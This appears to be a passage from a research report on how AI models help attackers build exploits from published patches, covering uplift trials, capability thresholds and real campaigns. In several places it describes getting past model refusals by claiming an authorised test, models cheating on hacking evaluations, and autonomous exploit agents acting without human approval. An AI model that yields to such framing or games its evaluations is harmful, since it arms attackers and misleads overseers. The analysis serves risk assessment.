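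Guan and colleagues dealt with the problem by building a memory outside the model. Each copy of the worm sent any passwords it found to a shared store, and new copies learned which targets remained. A human team can share passwords too, but one person has to pass them on and another has to remember them. But the worm mostly shared facts about the network. Later copies had more passwords but were no better at writing exploits, and badly formed attack code caused two thirds of the failed exploits. The kind of judgement that Bajaj's expert supplied is harder to record for later copies.

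### Dependence on a provider

An AI agent that uses a commercial model sends its work to a company that can refuse it, record it or close the account. No company has this control over how a human attacker thinks through the same information.

Refusals depend heavily on how the attacker presents the task. In the December trial, Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused to take part, but ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models, met no refusals. Erdem told the models that they were carrying out an authorised test and repeated this if they refused early on. In 400 runs, no model kept refusing after being told again. Stricter filters can work much better, as OpenAI's did when Wang and colleagues made undisguised requests.

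Providers can also fail by accident. An overload at Anthropic cut short 39 of Erdem's 100 Claude runs, which an early draft of the paper wrongly counted as refusals. The software did not retry, but a more careful attacker would have set it up to do so.

An attacker can avoid all this by using an open-weight model, as the worm did, but that model may be weaker. Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models, exploited nothing in Wijayadi and colleagues' test. The worm shows that a weaker model can still exploit common flaws on badly maintained machines.

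### Converging on the same flaw

Skilled people tend to find different flaws. In the December trial, the ten professionals found 49 distinct flaws. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. Attackers that run on the same model have the same training and often the same tools, so they are more likely to look in the same places and try the same things there.

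Linux developers think that people using AI are finding the same bugs as each other. Tarreau said that duplicate bug reports from two different people now arrive daily, which had never happened before. Under the kernel's documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI should treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that these bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

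Some of the duplication would occur even if the searchers had nothing in common. According to Tarreau, five to ten reports arrived each day in 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. If each of *n* reports lands at random on one of *m* flaws, the expected number of matching pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2*m*. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 flaws, 10 reports a month would produce a matching pair about once in two years, while 200 a month would produce about 20 pairs every month. A twentyfold increase in reports would therefore increase duplicates more than four-hundredfold.

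Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of overlap in *HoF-Bench*. They work for AISLE, a company whose AI system found the 95 flaws in their test. Ten small, cheap models each searched the files containing those flaws four times. With a short briefing on the code, all ten models found the same 21 flaws and all ten missed the same 11. If the models' successes had been independent of one another, one would expect fewer than one flaw in either group.

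That is a large overlap, but some of it may arise because certain flaws are easier for anyone to find, rather than because the models are similar. Eighteen of the 21 flaws that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP, and nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C. There was no human group for comparison. Mixing models helped a little. One search by each of four leading models found 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four searches by the best model alone.

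Agreement seems weaker on difficult flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws that public patches link to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none.

If attackers do converge on the same flaws, a single fix blocks many of them at once. However, an attacker who finds an unannounced flaw is then less likely to be the only one who knows about it, so keeping the flaw quiet until the fix is ready protects less than it used to.

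### The missing comparison

No study published by November 2026 seems to have given human experts and models the same patch or advisory under matched conditions. Most claims about speed instead compare a model's time in a laboratory with historical human times, as Xiao and colleagues did with WannaCry and Citrix Bleed, but the historical times covered more than writing an exploit.

Other studies compare models with the time people take on set tasks. Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that would take an expert about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Only 36 of the 127 short command-line tasks in one set from the Lyptus study have measured human times, according to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time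 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, assigns an estimated expert time to each of its own tasks. It warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard, so a ratio of average times may be a poor guide to any particular patch.

A matched test would give experts and agents the same new patches, tools and copies of the target, with the same deadline and the same definition of an exploit. It should separate experts who already know the product from those who don't, because the kernel case suggests this matters a lot. Ten experts working three eight-hour days at $60 an hour would cost $14,400, slightly less than Anthropic spent on its Windows exploits, although people who can write kernel exploits probably charge more. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of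 novices* reports that even people without security training can solve hard challenges with an agent. The researchers would therefore also have to decide whether the experts may use models.

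## How much a model adds to what a human attacker can do

Uplift is the difference between a person's chances of success with a model and without one. A contest between experts and agents would not measure this, because it would only show which of them writes better exploits. A person without a model still has search engines, published exploits and free tools such as Metasploit, a network-testing framework that includes many ready-made exploits. A model that can exploit only the flaws Metasploit already covers may score well on a benchmark, yet it adds little for someone who can use Metasploit.

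People also don't always use a model as well as they could. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with a language model did better than novices without one, but on many benchmarks they did worse than the model alone. The paper suggests this may be partly because they relied on the model too little. The tasks were biology problems, but a novice hacker could also ignore a model's good advice.

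Sometimes a score is too high because the model cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability. A shortcut that works only because of how a test is built would be useless against a real network.

A benchmark score can also understate how useful a model is. Bajaj and colleagues' kernel agent needed an expert's help to finish its exploit, so it would have failed a benchmark. The agent may still have helped the expert a good deal, but only a test with people could show how much.

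### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked a similar question about society as a whole. They were writing about open-weight models, which a developer can't monitor or take back once people have downloaded them. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what existing technology, or models already available, make possible. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

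1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without the model.
3. Establish what defences exist without it.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

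Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to automated vulnerability detection, or using software to find flaws, and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, and defenders could use the same tools and offer rewards to people who reported flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for this, but it was unclear whether these used open models, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with one. Closed models were not clearly safer either, because looking for flaws is often legitimate and a provider may not be able to tell an attacker from a defender.

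That judgement is now mostly of historical interest. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence. It also covered only the search for flaws. When a patch is released, defenders have already found the flaw, so an attacker who starts from the patch can skip most of that search and needs help mainly with the exploit.

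*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts comparing a model with existing tools but argues that a single comparison at release does not establish how much harm the model could cause later. Users may fine-tune the model to remove its protections, and stronger reasoning makes a model more useful to anyone who gets past them. The paper also criticizes most evaluations for still lacking a systematic comparison with a baseline.

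Another difficulty is that the baseline keeps changing. If developers compare each new model only with those already available, every release may seem to add little even as the total increase becomes very large. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A capability that only closed models have today may therefore be part of the baseline in half a year.

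OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, measures one of its biology thresholds against a baseline of the tools available in 2021. But it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it and remain more protective than the other developer.

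Comparing a model with its current rivals makes sense when a company is deciding whether to release it. A fixed baseline is better for judging whether language models have made publishing patches more dangerous, because that depends on how much more attackers can do now than when people had to do all the work themselves.

### Trials with people

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of how much a language model helps people hack. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its staff, half of them experts in attacking systems and half in technical jobs outside security. Each volunteer spent an hour on a practice challenge from the training site Hack The Box, with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. The researchers counted how many phases each person completed,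 from scouting the network to gaining higher privileges on the machine.

The novices completed 22 percent more phases with the model and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. No novice finished a whole challenge in either session, and one participant said the model was as bad at this kind of task as they were.

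Everyone used the model in the second session, so what they learned in the first hour may have improved their later scores. Some second sessions may have overlapped with volunteers' meetings, and some volunteers hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. Either could have lowered the later scores. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the trial could have detected only large effects. Since Llama 3 405B is also far behind current models, the result is weak evidence about the risk today.

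A later trial avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the UK's AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

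The researchers tested whether AI helped people complete three attack chains from start to finish. Most of the effects were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The trial was too small to measure an effect of this size precisely. If half the participants were novices and all of them tried the easiest chain, there were about 39 novices in each group. The 95 percent interval around an 18-point difference would then extend roughly 20 points in each direction, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 40 points. The harder chains are uninformative because nearly everyone in both groups failed them, so the trial can't distinguish a model that doesn't help from one that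 helps a lot but not enough to complete the chain.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the chatbots mainly gave them some basic skills or the motivation to keep going, and helped less with each later task. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, the finishers in the AI group were less skilled on average, and the speedup for any one novice could be larger than 2.2-fold.

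Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and a fifth of the whole AI group had to follow up three or more times.

### From chatbots to agents

Within months, RAND gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

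RAND concludes that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and no novices took part. One model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so at least one attempt had a head start. RAND considers this a danger in itself, because an agent could exploit an earlier break-in that the victim had not fully cleaned up.

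When an agent can do a whole task, its benchmark score becomes a better guide to uplift for novices. A novice who could not do the task alone and leaves it entirely to the agent should succeed about as often as the agent does. So on RAND's hardest challenges, where people almost always failed, uplift could now be close to 100 percentage points. But a practice challenge comes with a target that is known to be vulnerable and nobody is defending. A novice attacking a real organisation would have to find such a target and handle whatever the agent could not.

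As of November 2026, we had found no trial of people using Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra or another model of their generation. Xiao and colleagues did not test novices, although they claim that an attacker needs no specialised expertise.

### Do novices or experts gain more?

RAND's trial weakly suggests that novices gain more than people with technical training, which would fit other studies where AI narrowed skill gaps. Results from a large hacking competition suggest the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Hack The Box's results from a three-day event with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 teams were made up only of people. Overall, the teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time. Elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many, while less skilled teams with agents had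 weaker results.

This was a competition, and there is no sign that agents were assigned to teams at random. The elite teams that used them may already have been stronger or more practised with AI, so the 4.1 figure probably overestimates what agents would add to an average expert team.

The two findings may also be compatible, because they measure different things. RAND's 18 points concern whether a person finishes at all. An expert who would have finished anyway can't improve on that measure, but could still finish much sooner and move on to another task. The competition counted tasks completed in a fixed time, which rewards speed and the ability to direct several pieces of work at once. A model that learns from published security writing could therefore create some new attackers and also let existing ones attack more targets.

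### One faster step in a long campaign

The time an expert saves depends on how much of the work the model speeds up. In an invented example, a campaign takes 50 hours, 30 of them spent writing the exploit. If a model makes that step 20 times faster, it takes 1.5 hours. The other 20 hours are unchanged, so the whole campaign takes 21.5 hours.

Gain in speed = 50 ÷ (20 + 30/20) = 50 ÷ 21.5 ≈ 2.3

Writing the exploit 20 times faster, in 1.5 hours instead of 30, makes a 50-hour campaign only 2.3 times faster. Even if the model wrote the exploit instantly, the other 20 hours of work would remain, so the campaign could be at most 2.5 times faster (50 ÷ 20). Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

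The result changes if the attacker reuses the exploit or if the model helps with the other work too:

| Campaign | Without the model | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target | 50 hours | 21.5 hours | 2.3 times |
| Ten targets, one exploit | 230 hours | 201.5 hours | 1.1 times |
| One target, other work also twice as fast | 50 hours | 11.5 hours | 4.3 times |

In the second row, the attacker writes the exploit once but spends 20 hours on each target. The model saves little time because writing the exploit is a small part of the work. An attacker going after many organisations would gain more from a model that could also find targets and move through their networks.

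All of this assumes that the attacker could have written the exploit without the model. An attacker who could not would never have finished the campaign, so there is no original time to compare with. In that case, the model's contribution has to be measured as an increase in the chance of success.

Suppose a beginner has a 10 percent chance of getting through every other step of an attack but no chance of writing the exploit. If a model produces a working exploit 40 percent of the time, the beginner's chance of completing the attack rises from zero to 4 percent (0.4 × 0.1). That is a small increase for one person, but a thousand such beginners would carry out about 40 successful attacks instead of none. If they also had no chance at another step, such as getting the exploit to its target, none of the attacks would succeed.

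It therefore makes sense to test the steps where human attackers get stuck. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing on bottlenecks where a little help could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

Models are also becoming able to automate some of the work that follows an exploit. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

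AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished three of ten.

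With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could be chance. The exact 95 percent confidence intervals are about 7 to 65 percent for three of ten and about 26 to 88 percent for six of ten. The later version's results on Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, make a real improvement more likely. It finished three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had never completed one.

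The models in AISI's test started with access to the network. In a real attack, an N-day exploit might provide that access, so the test roughly covers the part of a campaign that the experiments with patches leave out. It does not show how often a model would succeed at both parts in a row.

AISI's network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. A real intruder who behaved like that might be caught long before step 32. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that its tests can't establish whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably get better results.

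The test did not compare people working with and without the model, so it does not measure uplift directly. But without the model, a beginner would almost certainly fail at a task that takes an expert 20 hours. If beginners could direct Mythos Preview as well as AISI's staff did, most of its success rate on this network would be uplift for them.

### What OpenAI's thresholds measure

AI developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels for hacking:

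| Level | What the model can do | When it needs safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Before release, with security controls during development |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal | During development as well as before release |

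OpenAI's High and Critical levels for hacking describe what a model can automate, not how much better a person does with it. By contrast, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts lowering the barriers for malicious actors as one way that models create hacking risk, but a model can reach High or Critical for hacking without anyone measuring how far it lowers those barriers.

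OpenAI's explanations also make the boundary between High and Critical less clear. *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that a model at High could either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first ability sounds much like Critical. The difference seems to be how many systems the model can break into and whether it needs a person to guide it.

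On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, Lee's test of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview had fully exploited about half of them. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have been trained on some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On this test, Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

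In expert-led assessments, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Anthropic's Firefox test did not include a sandbox escape. Astra also combined several operating system flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can do work that once needed rare expertise. However, OpenAI was judging its own model, and it does not explain how much direction the experts gave or report any trial with novices. If Astra needs no guidance, a novice with unrestricted access should be able to get much of the same result, so the designation suggests high uplift but does not measure it.

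The Critical level is also a poor guide to how dangerous defensive writing has become, because a much weaker model might let a beginner exploit a published flaw on an unpatched server. For such N-days, the important change may come well before a model reaches Critical.

Astra's results in these tests reflect what it can do through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defensive security work that most users won't have access to. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get around the models' restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI also uses separate filters and refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

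## What has been seen in real attacks

Experiments can show that a model can turn a patch into an exploit, but not that criminals use models this way. In March 2026, investigators who respond to break-ins still thought AI had made little difference. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Google-owned Mandiant, in its annual report, declined to call 2025 the year when AI began to cause breaches directly.

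Attackers were already using AI by then. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that depended on a model working as an agent. But Mandiant was judging a whole year of breaches, and one campaign would hardly change the total. Early in 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, described them as only "beginning to show interest" in building agents.

### A zero-day probably written with AI

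In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. Google's warning to the tool's maker may have stopped the attack. The attackers' own errors probably also hindered it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

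Google's researchers examined the attackers' script and found long explanatory comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. These are good reasons to think a model wrote it. Google also had "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw, but the evidence for this is weaker. Its researchers pointed out that the flaw came from a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, which models are good at noticing and older tools tend to miss. But a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the script, which would have looked much the same.

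No defender had written about this flaw, so the case is poor evidence about learning from defensive writing. Two other observations in the same report are more relevant. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze CVEs and check proofs of concept. Google thought the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. Other attackers tried an add-on for Claude Code containing more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases from WooYun, a Chinese site where researchers reported flaws. The add-on gives the model these cases before it examines new code. Google did not connect either activity to a particular break-in.

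### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. In late August 2026 it learned that attackers were exploiting its product, and it reproduced the flaw with help from a university customer's security team, according to Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026). The attackers were combining two flaws to let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. The first attacks were zero-days, but a larger campaign followed once patches were out. That campaign left the most detailed public record so far of a real attacker using AI on a patch.

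The record exists because the attacker carelessly left a folder open to the internet. GreyNoise, a company that studies attacks by drawing them onto its own sensors, had been tracking the attacker's server since early July. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes how another security company traced an attack on a PaperCut server to the same machine and found the folder. It held exploit code, lists of targets and the AI agents' working notes. GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably speaks Russian. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

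Press accounts often say that the campaign started four days after disclosure, which merges the development work with the mass attack. The dated log kept by PaperCut (2026) and GreyNoise's timeline give this order:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August, 16:10 | PaperCut releases its first emergency patch |
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker downloads the advisory and the patched and unpatched software, then searches for public exploits |
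| 31 August, 15:55 | The agents compare the two versions and develop exploits |
| 31 August, 18:40 | First break-in, at a target in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker controls that organisation's whole Windows network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass attack begins and reaches 78 organisations within an hour |
| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker waited almost four days after the patch before starting, then went from an empty folder to a real break-in in just under four hours. The usual statistic, the time from patch to first exploitation, would be about four days for this attacker and would not show that the work took only hours. Four days is also not unusually fast, since human attackers exploited 12 percent of Mandiant's N-days from 2023 within a day of the patch.

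GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers in 48 countries and identified 395 of the organisations that ran them. The attacker took over the whole Windows network at 12 of them, or about 3 percent. The attacker did not follow up every break-in, so this is not a success rate. One route to full control relied on two flaws from 2021 that some victims had never patched. In at least one case, a Cloudflare web filter stopped the attack.

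The agents learned from the patch by comparing the two versions, but they also had other sources available. Hindustan Times reports that security researchers had used AI to build working attacks within a day of the disclosure, and the attacker searched for public exploits. PaperCut's advisory may also have helped. On 30 August, the company added log entries and file names left by earlier attackers to the advisory so that customers could check their own servers. Such traces reveal something about how an attack works, and the attacker downloaded the advisory the next day. With so many sources in use at once, it is hard to say how much the patch itself contributed.

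A person was clearly supervising the agents. The agents' notes mention requests from the "user" and a long scan that the user interrupted. At one point an agent asked for permission to continue. The attacker also gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, starting with Russia and China, but they didn't keep to it. GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised servers in eight of those countries.

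Blackpoint Cyber thinks AI helped mainly by saving human effort, since the attack used no new technique. The notes sort 291 failed targets by what went wrong. On 161, the exploit seemed to run but never produced the expected output. On another 60, it ran but could not create an administrator account. The software could attack 200 servers at once and retry the failures up to 100 times. The notes let a new session continue where the last one stopped. Criminals have carried out mass attacks like this without AI, and nobody knows how many people were behind this one, so the files can't show how much labour the agents saved.

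watchTowr, a security company that helped PaperCut improve its patches, goes further. It argues that a code comparison, some wording from an advisory or a credible rumour is now often enough to produce an exploit, "given enough tokens". PaperCut fits the first two. But watchTowr's own researchers are experts, so what they can do with a hint says little about a beginner.

A criminal used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to ITPro. Google described the campaign on 8 September.

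### Google's count of exploited flaws

Individual cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. On 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own figures in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The table combines the Google figures given in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

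| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws disclosed per month | not given | 5,045 in January, 10,740 in August |
| Flaws exploited | 127 | 141 |
| Flaws exploited per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days exploited per month | 8 | 11 |
| High-risk flaws exploited | 28 | 75 |

August was unusual, with 22 zero-days exploited, as Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) notes.

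Google attributes most of the growth in exploitation to N-days. It suggests that attackers may find it easier to have models analyse patches, announcements and proofs of concept than to look for new zero-days. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) quotes Google's cautious wording in its headline. In its summary of the same research, Google is less cautious and describes AI as "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation.

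The suggestion is based on the idea that a model has much less to read for an N-day. It may have to search an entire program to find a zero-day, but for an N-day it needs mainly the old code, the new code and the maker's notes. This explains well why models do better with N-days, and it fits the laboratory results on patches. But N-days are easier for people too, for the same reason, so models will increase the number of attacks only if they also do this reading faster or more cheaply than people did before.

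The figures support Google's account less strongly than the headlines suggest. Eight zero-days a month would make 96 in 2025, leaving 31 N-days among the 127 exploited flaws. Eleven a month would make 88 by August 2026, leaving 53 N-days among the 141. N-days therefore rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, and zero-days from 8 to 11. N-days account for about four of the seven extra flaws exploited each month, though the true share could be higher or lower because the monthly averages are rounded. August accounts for much of the rise in zero-days, which averaged only about 9.4 a month over the other seven months.

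More disclosures would lead to more exploitation even if attackers had not changed. Google found that attackers exploited one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, which implies about 61,000 disclosures by the end of August. Bajaj and colleagues counted 48,244 in 2025. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited therefore fell slightly, from 0.26 percent in 2025 to 0.23 percent in 2026.

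The growth in disclosures may not fully explain the rise in exploited N-days. If exploited N-days had grown only in line with disclosures, attackers would have exploited about 39 by August rather than 53. The excess of 14 is small enough to be chance, although attackers had also had less time to exploit the 2026 flaws. Google warns that when monthly counts are in the tens, one large campaign or a vendor's release schedule can shift them.

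The increase in attacks on high-risk flaws is harder to dismiss. Attackers exploited about four times as many of these flaws a month as in 2025, while disclosures of them rose less, from 131 in January to 350 in August. Attackers may be getting better at choosing and using serious flaws, or defenders may be finding more flaws that are worth attacking. Google reports that half of the flaws it identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. An AI research agent found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of disclosure. In a case like this, AI contributes to the attack by helping defenders find the flaw, whether or not the attackers use a model.

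VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives some evidence that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be attacked than others. The company attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and could confirm exploitation of 14, or 1.3 percent, close to the overall rate.

Exploitation was also rising before 2026. Rapid7, another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Mandiant did not blame the 2025 breaches on AI.

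Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, quoted by ITPro, gave two possible reasons why zero-days had risen only slightly. Models may be good with known flaws but not yet able to find many important new ones, or attackers may be finding zero-days with AI and keeping them secret. He thought the second less likely because so many researchers are looking for the same flaws.

### The dispute over speed

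If models make attackers faster, the time between disclosure and exploitation should shrink. It seems to be shrinking, but published figures differ widely. Mandiant's average had fallen to five days by 2023. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

These numbers measure different things. Mandiant's average includes attacks before disclosure, which pull it down, while VulnCheck measures the time from when a flaw's CVE entry is published to when the flaw is added to a list of those known to be exploited. A flaw is added only after someone notices and reports an attack, so the true delay before the first attack is often shorter.

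The choice of start date can also distort these counts. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*) that makers sometimes publish an advisory first, attackers then exploit the flaw, and the CVE entry comes last. A count based on CVE dates treats this as exploitation before disclosure, even though the attackers may have learned about the flaw from the advisory, which would make it a case of attackers learning from published security writing.

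Google Threat Intelligence Group avoids that problem in its review of 2025 by defining a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is public. But open-source projects often publish a fix in their code days or weeks before users can install it, as happened with cohttp and Firefox. If analysts count from the installable release, they will record an attack during that period as a zero-day, even if the attacker's model found the flaw by reading the fix.

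The median delay between disclosure and exploitation can also fall without attackers getting any faster. Suppose attackers exploit flaws at delays spread evenly over the year after disclosure. If the number of flaws disclosed each month stays constant, the median delay among those first exploited in a given month is six months. If that number doubles every eight months, the median falls to about four and a half months, because more of the available flaws are recent. This is a drop of a quarter, compared with a third in VulnCheck's figures. Disclosures doubled over seven months in 2026, so this growth may explain at least part of VulnCheck's drop.

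A better measure would follow all the flaws disclosed in one month and count those that attackers exploit within, say, 30 days. VulnCheck comes fairly close to this when it reports that early exploitation isn't growing as fast as the number of CVEs.

### PHP and the broken exploits

When PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October for the flaws Wiz had found, outsiders already had the video and an early copy of the corrected code, which they could compare with the old version. Hundreds of proofs of concept that did not work followed, and security teams had to test them while also watching for real attacks.

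The exploits were seen to fail, and models probably wrote them, though this is inferred from how many appeared so quickly. Many people seem to have asked a model for an exploit and published the answer without checking it. The published exploits can't show how often models fail to produce a working one, because anyone who got a working exploit had good reasons to keep it private.

### ARTEX

ARTEX, a free kit for testing an organisation's defences with AI agents, appeared on GitHub in July. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, hospitals, government departments and others. Its developer had removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid edition were still circulating. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, some of which may have belonged to legitimate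 testers.

In some attacks, ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. Attackers used it against financial institutions in South Korea and took personal information on about 67,000 people. In another campaign, they went through a cloud backup service to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts.

ARTEX has no model of its own. According to the FBI, the attackers mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models, partly because these did not visibly refuse once a request mentioned security testing. The FBI also says the kit lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns, which is the most direct official support for the idea that AI makes beginners more capable attackers. However, this describes what the kit makes possible, and the published details do not establish how skilled these attackers were.

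A defender published ARTEX, but using it is closer to running a ready-made exploit than to learning from a patch. Defenders have had the same problem with Metasploit for years. Unlike Metasploit, an AI kit can adjust its next step to what it finds, although Google says the current tools find and exploit only simple flaws.

### exploit_agent

The closest match to the threat model came last. In the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, Google reported finding software called exploit_agent on a server that someone had left open to the internet. The software was connected to several language models, some commercial and some running on the operator's own machines. It repeated four steps:

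1. Compare the code of popular web applications before and after a fix.
2. Look for the flaw that the fix removed.
3. Write an exploit.
4. Run the exploit without waiting for anyone's approval.

Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop". A person had still built the system and supplied the models.

The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing webshells, hidden programs that let an intruder return, as well as stolen data. One script removed rival attackers' webshells. The operator seemed particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, though comments in a configuration file were in Russian.

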